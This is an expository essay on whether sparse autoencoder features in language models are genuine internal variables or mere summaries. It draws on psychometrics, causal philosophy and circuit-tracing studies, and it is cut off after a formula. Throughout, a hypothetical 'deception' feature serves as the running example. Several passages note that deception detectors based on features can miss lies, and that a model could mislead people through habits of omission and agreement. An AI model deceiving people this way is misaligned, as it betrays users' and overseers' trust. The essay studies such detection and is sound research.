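According to a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the claim that concepts are directions has two requirements. When two concepts are present together, their contributions must add up, and when a concept is present more strongly, its contribution must get longer without changing direction. For example, if mild sarcasm adds (0.6, 0.8) to an activation, sarcasm three times as strong should add (1.8, 2.4).

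A model could store some things differently, for example by arranging the days of the week around a circle, where going further in one direction wouldn't mean "more Tuesday". The post argues that the definition can cover multidimensional concepts, but only those with certain shapes. The premise would also fail if a typical activation contained thousands of concepts at once, because the SAE's preference for a few active features would then be a mistake. The November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists linear representation and superposition among the field's "core hypotheses".

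Some direct evidence suggests that dictionaries capture more than patterns of wording. In every language that Templeton and colleagues tried, the bridge feature was, on average, the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. The SAE also did more than rediscover neurons. For 82 percent of the features sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

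It is harder to show that the recovered directions are the model's own. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can fully recover the underlying quantities if they are extremely sparse and don't overlap. But concepts in ordinary text overlap constantly. For example, almost any passage about the Golden Gate Bridge is also about bridges and San Francisco. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that nobody can measure how well a dictionary recovers the true concepts without already knowing what they are. Researchers can measure whether repeated training gives the same dictionary, but two dictionaries could match and both be wrong.

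Dictionaries are also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them, even in the largest dictionary. This is consistent with the realist claim that many features are the model's own variables, but it rules out the claim that the dictionary contains all of those variables.

### What a common cause would predict

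The psychiatric dispute helps to make the claim about behaviour more precise. Let the feature play the part of the disorder, and let its many effects on later layers and on the output play the part of the symptoms. A simple common-cause model of effect $j$ is

$$y_j = b_j f + e_j$$

where $f$ is the feature's strength, $b_j$ is how strongly this effect responds to it, and $e_j$ covers all other influences. The influences in $e_j$ must be unrelated to $f$ and to those on the other effects. Three predictions follow.

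Changing $f$ changes all of its effects together. If an experimenter raises $f$ by 2, each effect changes by $2b_j$. Suppose the bridge feature makes the model more likely to mention San Francisco ($b = 2$), the colour orange ($b = 1$) and fog ($b = 0.5$). Raising $f$ by 2 then raises these effects by 4, 2 and 1.

**Changing one effect doesn't change the others.** Blocking mentions of fog doesn't change $f$, so mentions of San Francisco and orange stay as likely as before, unlike in a symptom network, where symptoms affect one another.

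**The effects are independent once the feature is fixed.** Across many texts, the covariance of two effects is $b_i b_j$ times the variance of $f$. If $f$ has a variance of 1, the covariance for San Francisco and orange is 2. Among texts where $f$ has the same value, the covariance is zero.

The prediction about independence is the most useful for telling a variable from a summary. Suppose that separate layers wrote the two numbers in the activation (3, 4) from the first section, and that each number has its own effect on the output. Feature 3 points along (0.6, 0.8), so steering it changes both numbers and therefore both effects, even though it only summarises two unrelated things. Blocking one effect would also leave the other unchanged. But with the weights given in that section, feature 3 has a strength of 4.5 for (3, 4), (5, 2.5) and (1, 5.5). Among texts with this strength, a larger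 first number comes with a smaller second number, so the two effects are negatively related.

| | Feature is the model's own variable | Feature summarises two separate quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the feature moves all the effects | Yes | Yes |
| Changing one effect leaves the others alone | Yes | Yes |
| Effects are independent once the feature is fixed | Yes | No |

Experimenters should measure these effects on a single token, because over a longer reply the effects cause one another. Once the model has written "San Francisco", for example, those words become part of its input and make it more likely to mention fog.

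### A bridge and a sum

The best-known evidence for the realist view is a 2024 demonstration in which Templeton and colleagues fixed Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed strength. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally replied that it had none, but with the feature fixed it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, known as Golden Gate Claude, which brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question.

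One change had many effects, and they fitted the label. But the model could also have kept returning to the bridge if the feature only summarised several bridge-related quantities, or because the model was responding to its own earlier sentences. The label also fits less well when the feature fires weakly, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* adds that most of the texts on which it fires have nothing to do with the bridge. The demonstration set the feature far above its value on any of these texts, so it provides little evidence about what the feature does at the low values it usually has.

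A less famous experiment is better evidence. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on the names of functions that add numbers in computer code. It also fires on the name of a function that only calls another function to do the adding, but not if that other function multiplies. The team then gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and fixed the feature at five times its maximum. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

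To get 3, the model had to add the two numbers in the prompt, so later layers apparently used the changed direction to select which calculation to do. A general boost to words associated with addition would not explain this well, because 3 isn't one of them. Amplifying a feature for bridges, by contrast, might simply make words about bridges more likely.

A feature's effect can also change with the question in a way that makes sense. In the hand-picked prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played, a California feature was among the five with the largest effects. When Templeton and colleagues asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California feature had little effect, and the features for Bryant and the Lakers had the most.

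### Building circuits from features

Changing one feature and looking at the output leaves out everything in between. A circuit is a set of internal parts, with the links between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. Marks and colleagues developed a method for building circuits out of features and tested it on subject-verb agreement. After "The girl that the teacher sees", for example, the model should prefer "has" to "have". The method has four steps:

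1. Apply SAEs at many points in the model and write each activation as a sum of features and reconstruction error.
2. Run the model on this sentence and on "The girls that the teacher sees", and record every feature's strength on both.
3. Estimate how much the model's preference for "has" would change if one feature took its strength from the other sentence.
4. Keep the features with large estimated effects, and select the links between them in the same way.

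Running the model again for each feature would take too long, so the third step estimates each feature's effect from a slope. If the preference rises by 0.5 for each unit of a feature's strength, and the strength is 3 on one sentence and 1 on the other, the estimated effect of changing it from 3 to 1 is 0.5 × (1 − 3) = −1. Where this estimate is too rough, Marks and colleagues average the slope at ten points between the two strengths.

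They then check the circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value and measuring how much of the preference remains:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m$ is the preference for the correct verb, and "nothing" means that every part has its average value. If $m$ is 4 for the whole model, 0 for nothing and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. About 100 nodes (features or error terms) explained most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and about 500 did so in the larger Gemma-2-2B. Explaining even half of the behaviour with neurons instead of features took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and about 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B.

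The circuits also made sense to a human reader. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others marked the end of the clause about the teacher, and others promoted the matching verb. However, Marks and colleagues chose smaller circuits here so that they could label the nodes by hand. These circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and both had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

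Splitting activations into features and error works with any dictionary, even a random one, because the error makes up the difference. The support for realism comes from how few features are enough. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) weaken that support considerably in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at an unfair disadvantage by using a layer's output, which mixes the neurons' contributions. Using the neurons' own activations and a better way of estimating effects, they needed only about 200 neurons for almost perfect faithfulness on the same grammar tasks in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A small circuit therefore does not prove that its parts are the units the model uses.

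### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might reach the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin.

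They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the model's neurons with 30 million features spread across all its layers. For a given prompt, they add error terms to make up for what the transcoder gets wrong, and copy the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, from the original model. They can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features contribute to one another and to the answer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains why these contributions can be calculated separately. When the attention patterns and the other nonlinear steps are frozen at their values for one prompt, a feature's input is a sum of amounts from earlier features.

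Lindsey and colleagues removed the unimportant parts of the graph and sorted the remaining features by hand into groups with related meanings. The "Dallas" group activated the "Texas" group, and the "capital" group activated the "say a capital" group, which makes the model name a capital. Together, "Texas" and "say a capital" promoted "say Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use both methods.

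A graph of the replacement model can be wrong about the original model, so the researchers tested it by suppressing groups of features in the original. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.

The swap experiment then tested whether "Texas" was really a step on the way to the answer:

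1. Run the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and find the group of features for California.
2. Go back to the Dallas prompt, suppress the "Texas" group and activate the "California" group.
3. Let the model continue. It writes "Sacramento", the capital of California.

The prompt still mentioned Dallas, and the experimenters hadn't changed the request for a capital. The model seems to have found the capital of whichever state the edited features indicated. The experiment also worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger edit.

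An experiment on rhyme adds evidence about where the model uses a feature. Before the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and added one for "green", the final word changed if they made the edit at the line break, but not at any other token they tried. If the edit made "green" more likely wherever they applied it, the position shouldn't have mattered so much. They found such planning features in about half the poems they examined.

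These examples are selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also warn that some test results match the graph automatically, because the editing method holds the earlier layers at values the researchers set. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento".

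The swap is strong evidence that the model computes which state the question is about and uses the result. It is weaker evidence about individual features, because the experimenters changed whole sets of features they had grouped by hand. They also did not test whether the effects of "Texas" are independent once its strength is fixed, which would take many prompts.

### The same steps without a dictionary

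Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas study on Llama 3.1 8B using ordinary neurons. Their method picked out 257 neurons, and they selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" produced the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

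This result gives realists some support, since two methods are more likely to find the same intermediate step if the model really takes that step. But on that reading the model's own variable is "which state", and a group of features and a group of neurons are two ways of identifying it. Realists set out to defend the stronger claim that entries in the dictionary are themselves the variables.

Other researchers have extended circuit tracing since 2025. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies it to models that process images as well as text, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses it to study planning. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts it to image generators that start from noise and remove it step by step. Each of its graphs explains one feature, such as one for a cat's eyes, at one position and step, rather than a whole image. This work makes the method more useful, but it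 does little to test realism because it starts with learned features as its units of analysis.

### Must an explanation name real things?

Some philosophers of interpretability think only a realist account is good enough. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that explanations in this field must be "ontic", meaning that they consist of real entities rather than convenient idealisations, and must trace a continuous chain of causes. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists can't see but have good reason to believe in.

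They also give three conditions for an activation pattern to represent something, adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The pattern must carry information about the thing, the model must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the thing. The California swap meets the last condition well, because the edit led the model to treat a question about Dallas as if it were about a city in California.

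This account sets a standard for features but doesn't show that any particular feature meets it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't claim that SAE features do. Their definition implies that a "deception" feature that only summarises several quantities can't be part of a mechanistic explanation, however well it predicts lying. They note that using an SAE means assuming that the model's variables are sparse and linear, and they leave open how a model stores its variables.

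Their formal test doesn't settle the matter either. It counts an explanation as faithful if the activations it implies at each layer closely match the model's. In the two-number example, direction 3 alone can reproduce the activation exactly, and so can directions 1 and 2 together, which means both descriptions would pass at that layer.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there has to be one correct way to divide up a model. Biologists explain the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. Williams and colleagues also separate two meanings of "feature" that are conflated in the realist argument: the internal pattern that affects the model's behaviour, and the thing in the world that the pattern represents. Steering might show that a direction affects the output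 even if its label is wrong. A realist about the "deception" feature therefore has to show both that later layers use that direction and that it represents deception.

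## The view that features are summaries

Someone who doubts the realist view can accept nearly all of its experimental results, including that Claude talked about the bridge and that the edited Dallas prompt produced "Sacramento". They doubt that the features are the model's own units. In their view, the SAE makes its features out of whatever the activations contain, and a label such as "deception" is a convenient name for the result.

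This view has two versions, which psychologists have already distinguished. *Deconstructing the construct* (Schmittmann, Cramer and colleagues, 2013) describes three ways to understand an attribute such as depression. It could be a common cause of the symptoms, a composite that researchers build from the symptoms, or a system of symptoms that affect one another. The realist view of features resembles the common cause. The composite and the system correspond to two versions of the summary view, which make different predictions.

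### Scores and what goes into them

Psychologists call a measurement reflective if the thing they want to measure produces the answers. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, take their example from an American survey in which people rated their health and said how satisfied they were with it. If someone comes to feel healthier, both answers should improve. Answer $j$ is then

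$$y_j = \lambda_j \eta + e_j$$

where $\eta$ is the person's perceived health, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the answer responds to it, and $e_j$ covers everything else. The common-cause model of a feature and its effects has the same form.

In formative measurement, the score depends on the items instead. Suppose a researcher wants to compare the joint influence of age, sex and race on depression with the influence of education. She can combine the first three into one demographic score:

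$$C = w_0 + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3$$

Bollen and Bauldry call this a composite. It has no error term because the score is just a weighted sum of its parts. A rise in someone's demographic score does not make them older. They distinguish composites from a case that researchers often confuse with them, in which the items affect a real variable without fully determining it. For example, a hospital stay can make people feel less healthy, but so can many other things.

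A feature's strength fits the definition of a composite. In the two-number example from the first section, the strength of feature 3 is exactly $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 - 0.5$, with no error term, whenever that total is above zero. Every feature in every dictionary is a composite. The first version of the summary view adds that most features are only composites, so "deception" is a total that the SAE calculates from the activation but the model never uses.

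Bollen and Bauldry also point out that the best weights for a composite can change with the outcome a researcher wants to predict, whereas a real variable should combine its causes in the same way whatever it affects. Researchers could apply this to feature 3 by changing $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately and measuring two later effects. If both effects respond to $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8, they may well depend on one shared quantity. If one effect responds only to $x_1$ and the other only to $x_2$, no single set of weights works for both, and feature 3 is a summary.

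### One name for several parts

The second version follows the network account of depression. *Measurement targets for network constructs in psychopathology* (van Bork, Lunansky and Borsboom, 2024) compares a disorder to a lake. Water quality and biodiversity rise and fall together because each supports the other, so ecologists don't need a separate thing called "lake health" to explain the correlation. They can still summarise the lake's state with a number, much as a clinician can count a patient's active symptoms.

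"Deception" might be a name for several smaller quantities in a language model, such as whether someone has a secret, what another person believes and whether a statement is false. Early layers could compute some of these, and later layers could use them to compute the others. A feature labelled "deception" might then get stronger as more of them are present, or it might match only one of them.

The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…* describes a hypothetical SAE trained on a model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk. The SAE has a feature for "strategic deception", but the model has no such variable. The model's deception comes from a variable for power dynamics, among others, and the cases in these two games happen to lie in a similar direction. Anyone who relies on the feature to detect deception will miss cases that come from the same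 variable in other settings. DeLeeuw and colleagues' party game could be a real example, since the deception features stayed inactive during most of the lies.

There might even be no deception variable to find. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that a system can pursue an aim without representing it anywhere. Many animals spread their genes through a large number of separate behaviours, without needing anything inside them that represents reproductive fitness. A model could similarly mislead people through many small habits of omission and agreement. The author, who works on SAEs, accepts that models represent many concepts as directions but objects to assuming that they represent everything this way.

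### What the training loss rewards

One premise of the realist argument is that a model uses only a few concepts at a time. Only a few of an SAE's features will fire at a time whether or not this is true, because training penalises higher total activation or limits how many features can fire.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, shows how this pressure can hide the model's own variables. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary could have one feature for each colour and each shape, with two active at a time, or one feature for each kind of object, with one active at a time.

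Suppose the directions for colours and shapes have length one and are at right angles to each other. The activation for a blue square is the sum of two such directions, so its length is $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Both dictionaries can reconstruct it perfectly. The first uses "blue" and "square" at strength 1 each, a total of 2. The second uses only "blue square" at strength 1.41, so its penalty is about 30 percent lower. The SAE will therefore tend to learn "blue square", which combines two variables that the model represents separately.

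A small dictionary would limit this, because objects take up more entries than colours and shapes do. With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary of objects needs 100 entries, while one that lists colours and shapes separately needs 20. But researchers have built dictionaries with tens of millions of entries, which leaves plenty of room for combinations.

### Patterns the model does not use

An SAE can also pick up patterns that come from the text rather than the model. The forum post gives the hypothetical example of a language model trained on no Wikipedia pages, and an SAE trained on that model's activations for text that includes them. The SAE would probably find a feature for Wikipedia's citation style, because the pages resemble one another and so produce similar activations. But nothing in the model's training would have led it to dedicate a direction to that style.

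Some of these patterns could be by-products of the model's own calculations. In another example from the Apollo Research post, a layer uses ten neurons to approximate the square of a number $x$. The next layer uses only one weighted sum of the ten, which is close to $x^2$. All ten neurons vary with $x$, so an SAE trained on them will find several directions that look meaningful, but probably not that sum. The next layer's weights would identify it, but the SAE isn't trained on them.

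In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how interpretable features can look when there is no learned computation behind them. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers, so the models could not predict text, and trained SAEs on the activations. A language model then labelled 100 features from each SAE and used the labels to judge which tokens the features fired on. For the larger models, its judgements were about as accurate for the random versions as for the trained ones. A random network still gives similar activations to similar inputs, so patterns in the text survive in its activations.

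Features in the random models mostly fired on one or a few specific tokens, whereas those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Patterns in wording therefore can't easily explain a feature like the Golden Gate Bridge one, which fires across languages and on pictures. Heap and colleagues' result mainly shows that a label fitting a feature well is poor evidence that the feature is a real variable.

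Other common tests have the same weakness. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The reconstructions still accounted for about 71 percent of the variance. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43 percent of the directions, and 99.9 percent when all were equally common. An SAE can therefore find the true units under favourable conditions, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that it has found them.

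They then trained SAEs on real language models while holding either the features' directions or the rules for when they fire at or near random starting values. These handicapped SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones:

| Test | Handicapped SAEs | Normal SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well labels fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
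| Making a targeted change by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most awkward for realists, because they rely heavily on interventions. However, one of the three handicaps was fairly mild, since it let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start. A turn of 37 degrees is enough to give a direction an overlap of 0.6 with one that was initially orthogonal to it.

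### More than one good dictionary

The loss also leaves some choices completely open. For example, a dictionary might have one "deception" feature that fires at strength 4 on lies in both novels and business emails. If two features with the same direction replaced it, one for novels and one for emails, each text would still get one feature at strength 4. The reconstruction and the penalty would stay the same, so the loss can't determine whether there is one kind of deception here or two.

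Dictionaries can differ in less obvious ways. The Apollo Research post describes a hypothetical case in which activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions. The model approximates the curve with 100 directions, which are closer together where it needs more precision. An SAE with 500 features divides the same curve differently, because it is trained to reconstruct the activations and has no information about where the model needs precision. Both divisions describe the curve well, and we can't tell from the activations alone which one the model uses.

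A layer may also have no single correct division into features. One later step might respond to blue squares and another to anything blue. Each of the two dictionaries for coloured shapes would then be correct for one of the steps.

The forum post proposes a test in which someone is given five real features and five made-up ones with similar properties, and has to tell which are which without using the dataset. If the features belong to the model, its weights should act differently on the real ones. The Apollo Research post recommends building information about the model's computation into the method from the start, for example by training on several layers at once or by analysing the weights directly.

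### What each version predicts

The two-number example shows how ablation could distinguish a composite from one of the model's own variables. Feature 3 has a strength of 4.5 on three different activations, so ablating it subtracts (2.7, 3.6) from each.

| Activation before | Activation after | Combined quantity left, $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ | First number left, $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
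| (5, 2.5) | (2.3, −1.1) | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| (1, 5.5) | (−1.7, 1.9) | 0.5 | −1.7 |

If later layers use the combined quantity, ablation leaves them with the same amount in all three cases. But suppose a behaviour occurs whenever the first number is above 0.5, regardless of the second. The behaviour occurs in all three cases before the ablation, and afterwards it stops in the first and third but continues in the second. The composite version therefore predicts that removing the feature will stop the behaviour on some texts but not others, even if the feature was equally strong on all of them.

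If a feature is a composite, amplifying it should have side effects. Doubling the strength of feature 3 adds 2.7 to the first number and 3.6 to the second, even on texts where the model would have raised only one. If a "deception" feature combines secrecy with false statements, amplifying it could make a model lie when it would otherwise only have kept quiet.

For the cluster version, let $S$ be how strongly the model represents that there is a secret, $B$ how much it represents about the other person's beliefs, and $F$ the model's tendency to say something false. Suppose $B = 1 + 0.5S$ and $F = 0.5S + 0.5B$.

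| | $S$ | $B$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove $S$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Remove $B$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Amplify $S$ to 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Amplifying $S$ raises all three quantities, so an experimenter who only did this could easily mistake $S$ for a deception variable. Removing $S$ or $B$ is more informative. Removing either one weakens the tendency to say something false but doesn't eliminate it, because the other part still contributes.

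Retraining the SAE on different texts should also give different results in each case. If a feature is one of the model's own variables, the new SAE should usually find it again. A composite should change with the training texts, because it depends on which quantities tend to occur together. In a cluster, the separate parts should reappear, but the "deception" label might move from one to another. The Apollo Research post reports that features depend heavily on the SAE's training data, which fits the composite version best. However, an SAE could also miss a real variable that rarely changed in its training texts.

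### Where the comparison with psychiatry fails

Researchers can set a value inside a language model to zero and run the model again on the same input, whereas psychiatrists can't remove a patient's guilt and repeat the same week. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, count such experiments on models among the advantages of machine learning over psychology. They also note that researchers can control what a model learns in training. But full access to a model's internal values doesn't determine how researchers should group them.

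SAE features also differ from depression in that nobody doubts they exist. Psychiatrists argue about whether any condition underlies the symptoms of depression, but anyone can look up an SAE feature's formula and calculate its strength exactly. Researchers do have to infer the model's own variable, so that variable is the better counterpart to depression as a hidden cause.

The cluster version also can't include the loops that make a disorder persist, because the layers run in one direction. In the example above, $S$ affects $B$ but can't be affected by it.

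Measurement invariance is one idea from psychological testing that does carry over to dictionaries. A test has this property if people with the same level of a trait tend to answer in the same way, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues use this requirement to criticise researchers who give human personality tests to language models. Similarly, if a "deception" feature has a strength of 5 on a novel and 5 during a conversation with a user, the two readings should mean the same thing, but nobody can assume that they do.

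### The realist reply

Realists can agree that an outside tool calculates every feature, because a calculated feature can still track something real. For example, the average of three thermometer readings is calculated entirely from those readings, but it tracks the room temperature that caused them.

Steering a feature changes the activation that later layers receive, whereas writing down a higher average temperature doesn't warm a room. If the feature's direction matches one that those layers read, steering also changes the model's own variable.

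The reply refutes the claim that features must be mere summaries because an SAE calculates them, but it doesn't show that any particular feature matches a variable in the model. The arguments about sparsity, data and uniqueness show how a dictionary can fail to match the model's variables, and Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that the usual scores wouldn't reveal the failure. It seems sensible to treat a new feature as a summary until it passes a test that a summary would probably fail. One such test is whether ablating the feature works equally well across texts on which it is equally strong.

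### Using dictionaries to discover concepts

Some researchers find SAEs useful without settling whether features are causes or summaries. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are best suited to discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for, and that simpler methods often do better for concepts researchers already have in mind. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, in which classifiers using SAE features did not beat classifiers using the model's activations directly. One reason is that an SAE's reconstruction loses some information in the activation.

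Discovery works differently. Suppose a researcher wants to know what makes people click on news headlines. In the procedure Peng and colleagues describe, the researcher:

1. trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines;
2. selects the features that best predict clicks;
3. has a language model label those features;
4. checks directly whether headlines that fit each label get more clicks.

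The last step, checking the label, no longer uses the features, so if a feature for questions misses half of the headlines that ask one, the researcher will still count them all. By contrast, a lie detector that missed half of the lies would be much less useful. Peng and colleagues also describe a study that used this approach on human ratings of chatbot replies and found that raters often preferred toxic replies.

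A summary is enough for this kind of work, because the conclusion is about headlines or ratings, not about how a model works. Peng and colleagues also count Lindsey and colleagues' study of rhyme planning as a discovery, but its conclusion was about the model, so it needed support from interventions. In research into how models work, taking the pragmatic position only postpones the question of whether features are real.

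Using SAEs to discover concepts also has limited value for safety. SAEs could help auditors find an unexpected, worrying tendency, which they could then test for by other means. But finding no worrying features wouldn't show that a model is safe, especially if some tendencies have no variable of their own. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers may consider it more important to act on known concepts. Preventing deception involves acting on a known concept.

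## The view that a summary can itself be a cause

If someone touches a pan at 200 °C and burns their hand, most people would say that the temperature caused the burn. Yet temperature summarises the average energy of a huge number of particles, and no single particle has a temperature. If temperature can be both a cause and a summary, a sparse feature may be both too. A sparse autoencoder could calculate a "deception" feature from several smaller quantities, and that feature might still cause the model to lie.

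Not every summary can be a cause, though. The average of a pan's temperature and its price also summarises the pan, but raising the price raises that average without making the pan more likely to burn anyone. The middle position needs a rule that counts temperature as a cause and excludes averages like this one.

### When the details stop mattering

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, offers such a rule, which he calls conditional irrelevance. Take a coarse variable (temperature), the details beneath it (the motions of the molecules) and an effect (the burn). The details are conditionally irrelevant to the effect if:

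1. some change to the coarse variable changes the effect;
2. some change to the details changes the effect;
3. once an experimenter fixes the coarse variable, no further change to the details that is compatible with its value changes the effect.

The third requirement matters most. Many arrangements of molecules give the same temperature, and temperature counts as a cause of the burn only if all those arrangements would burn the hand equally.

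Woodward argues only that the coarse explanation is no worse for this effect than a molecular one would be, and that people can actually write it down. He also accepts that perfect conditional irrelevance may be uncommon. Even for a gas, it holds for almost all arrangements of molecules. In other cases it may hold only within the range of values that are likely to occur. This limit matters for features because experimenters often steer them far outside their usual range.

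How strictly to define "cause" is partly a matter of choice. On a weak standard, a variable is a cause if at least one way of changing it changes the effect. On a stricter one, every way of making a particular change to it must have the same result. Woodward sees advantages in both, but he asks for the stricter one for coarse variables. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, he says that a variable doesn't count as a cause if its effect depends on which details produce its value. The bridge demonstration easily meets the weak standard, but it is much less clear whether it meets the strict one.

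### Total cholesterol

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives the standard example of a summary that fails the strict test. Suppose researchers find that people with high cholesterol get more heart disease, so they recommend diets that lower cholesterol. They don't know that total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

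With some invented numbers, let each unit of LDL raise a risk score by 2 and each unit of HDL lower it by 1. Three diets all raise total cholesterol by 10:

| | Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet A | +10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
| Diet B | 0 | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| Diet C | +5 | +5 | +10 | +5 |

Raising the total by 10 has no definite effect on the risk until someone specifies the diet. Spirtes and Scheines call such a change an ambiguous manipulation.

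In their own version, each kind of cholesterol is either high or low, and the total is "medium" if exactly one is high. When the total is medium, the probability of heart disease is 0.8 if LDL is high and 0.1 if HDL is high. Their figures imply that 61 percent of people with a medium total have heart disease, because a medium total more often comes from high LDL than from high HDL. A doctor who used that figure to predict the result of a diet would be wrong whether the diet left LDL or HDL high.

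A randomised trial might not reveal the problem. If everyone in the trial followed the same diet, it would give one clear answer, even though another diet would have given a different one. In *Reflections on Some Strategies for Causal Inference in Psychiatry*, Woodward adds that several trials with different mixtures might reveal the problem, because their results would disagree. He suspects that some variables in psychiatry are like this. Socioeconomic status, for example, combines income, education and much else, and extra income from a grant may affect mental health differently from extra income from longer working hours.

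Spirtes and Scheines also describe a case in which total cholesterol works as a cause. If a medium total gives a 0.3 probability of heart disease whether HDL or LDL is high, a doctor can ignore the mixture. The total is still a sum, but here it behaves like temperature. In the same example, though, HDL causes a second disease and LDL a third, and the total's effect on those still depends on the mixture. Whether a summary is a good cause can therefore depend on which effect is being considered.

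### A feature that combines two mechanisms

A feature can fail in the same way. Suppose someone has labelled feature 3 from the earlier example, whose strength is $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 - 0.5$, "deception". Suppose also that $x_1$ measures how ready the model is to say false things and $x_2$ measures how inclined it is to keep a secret. Secrecy often makes the model stay silent, so its tendency to lie is $2x_1 - x_2$. Its tendency to change the subject is $3x_1 + 4x_2$, which depends on the two numbers in the same proportions as the feature does.

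Starting from the activation (3, 4), here are three ways to raise the feature's strength by 3:

| | New activation | Change in tendency to lie | Change in tendency to change the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text raises $x_1$ | (8, 4) | +10 | +15 |
| The text raises $x_2$ | (3, 7.75) | −3.75 | +15 |
| An experimenter steers the feature | (4.8, 6.4) | +1.2 | +15 |

Feature 3 is as good a cause of changes of subject as temperature is of its own effects. This would be true even if one later layer read only $x_1$, another read only $x_2$, and no part of the model calculated the total. The feature then wouldn't be one of the model's own variables, but anyone who wanted to control how often the model changes the subject could safely treat it as one. An SAE would need some luck to find those proportions, though.

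For lying, the feature is as ambiguous as total cholesterol, but steering alone wouldn't show this. Steering moves the activation along a single direction, so it always adds the same mixture. In this example, it would raise the tendency to lie by 1.2 every time, just as a trial of one diet gives one clear answer. A real model's later layers are more complicated, so variation in a feature's measured effects can reveal a mixture. But even if steering has a consistent effect, the same rise in strength may have a different effect when the text produces it.

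### When a simple model matches a network

Woodward's rule covers one coarse variable and one effect. Interpretability researchers often want to claim something bigger, that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define when such a claim is true. Their definition compares two routes to an answer. One route changes something in the network, runs it and translates the result into the terms of the algorithm. The other makes the matching change in the algorithm and runs that. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both routes agree for every change under consideration:

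$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

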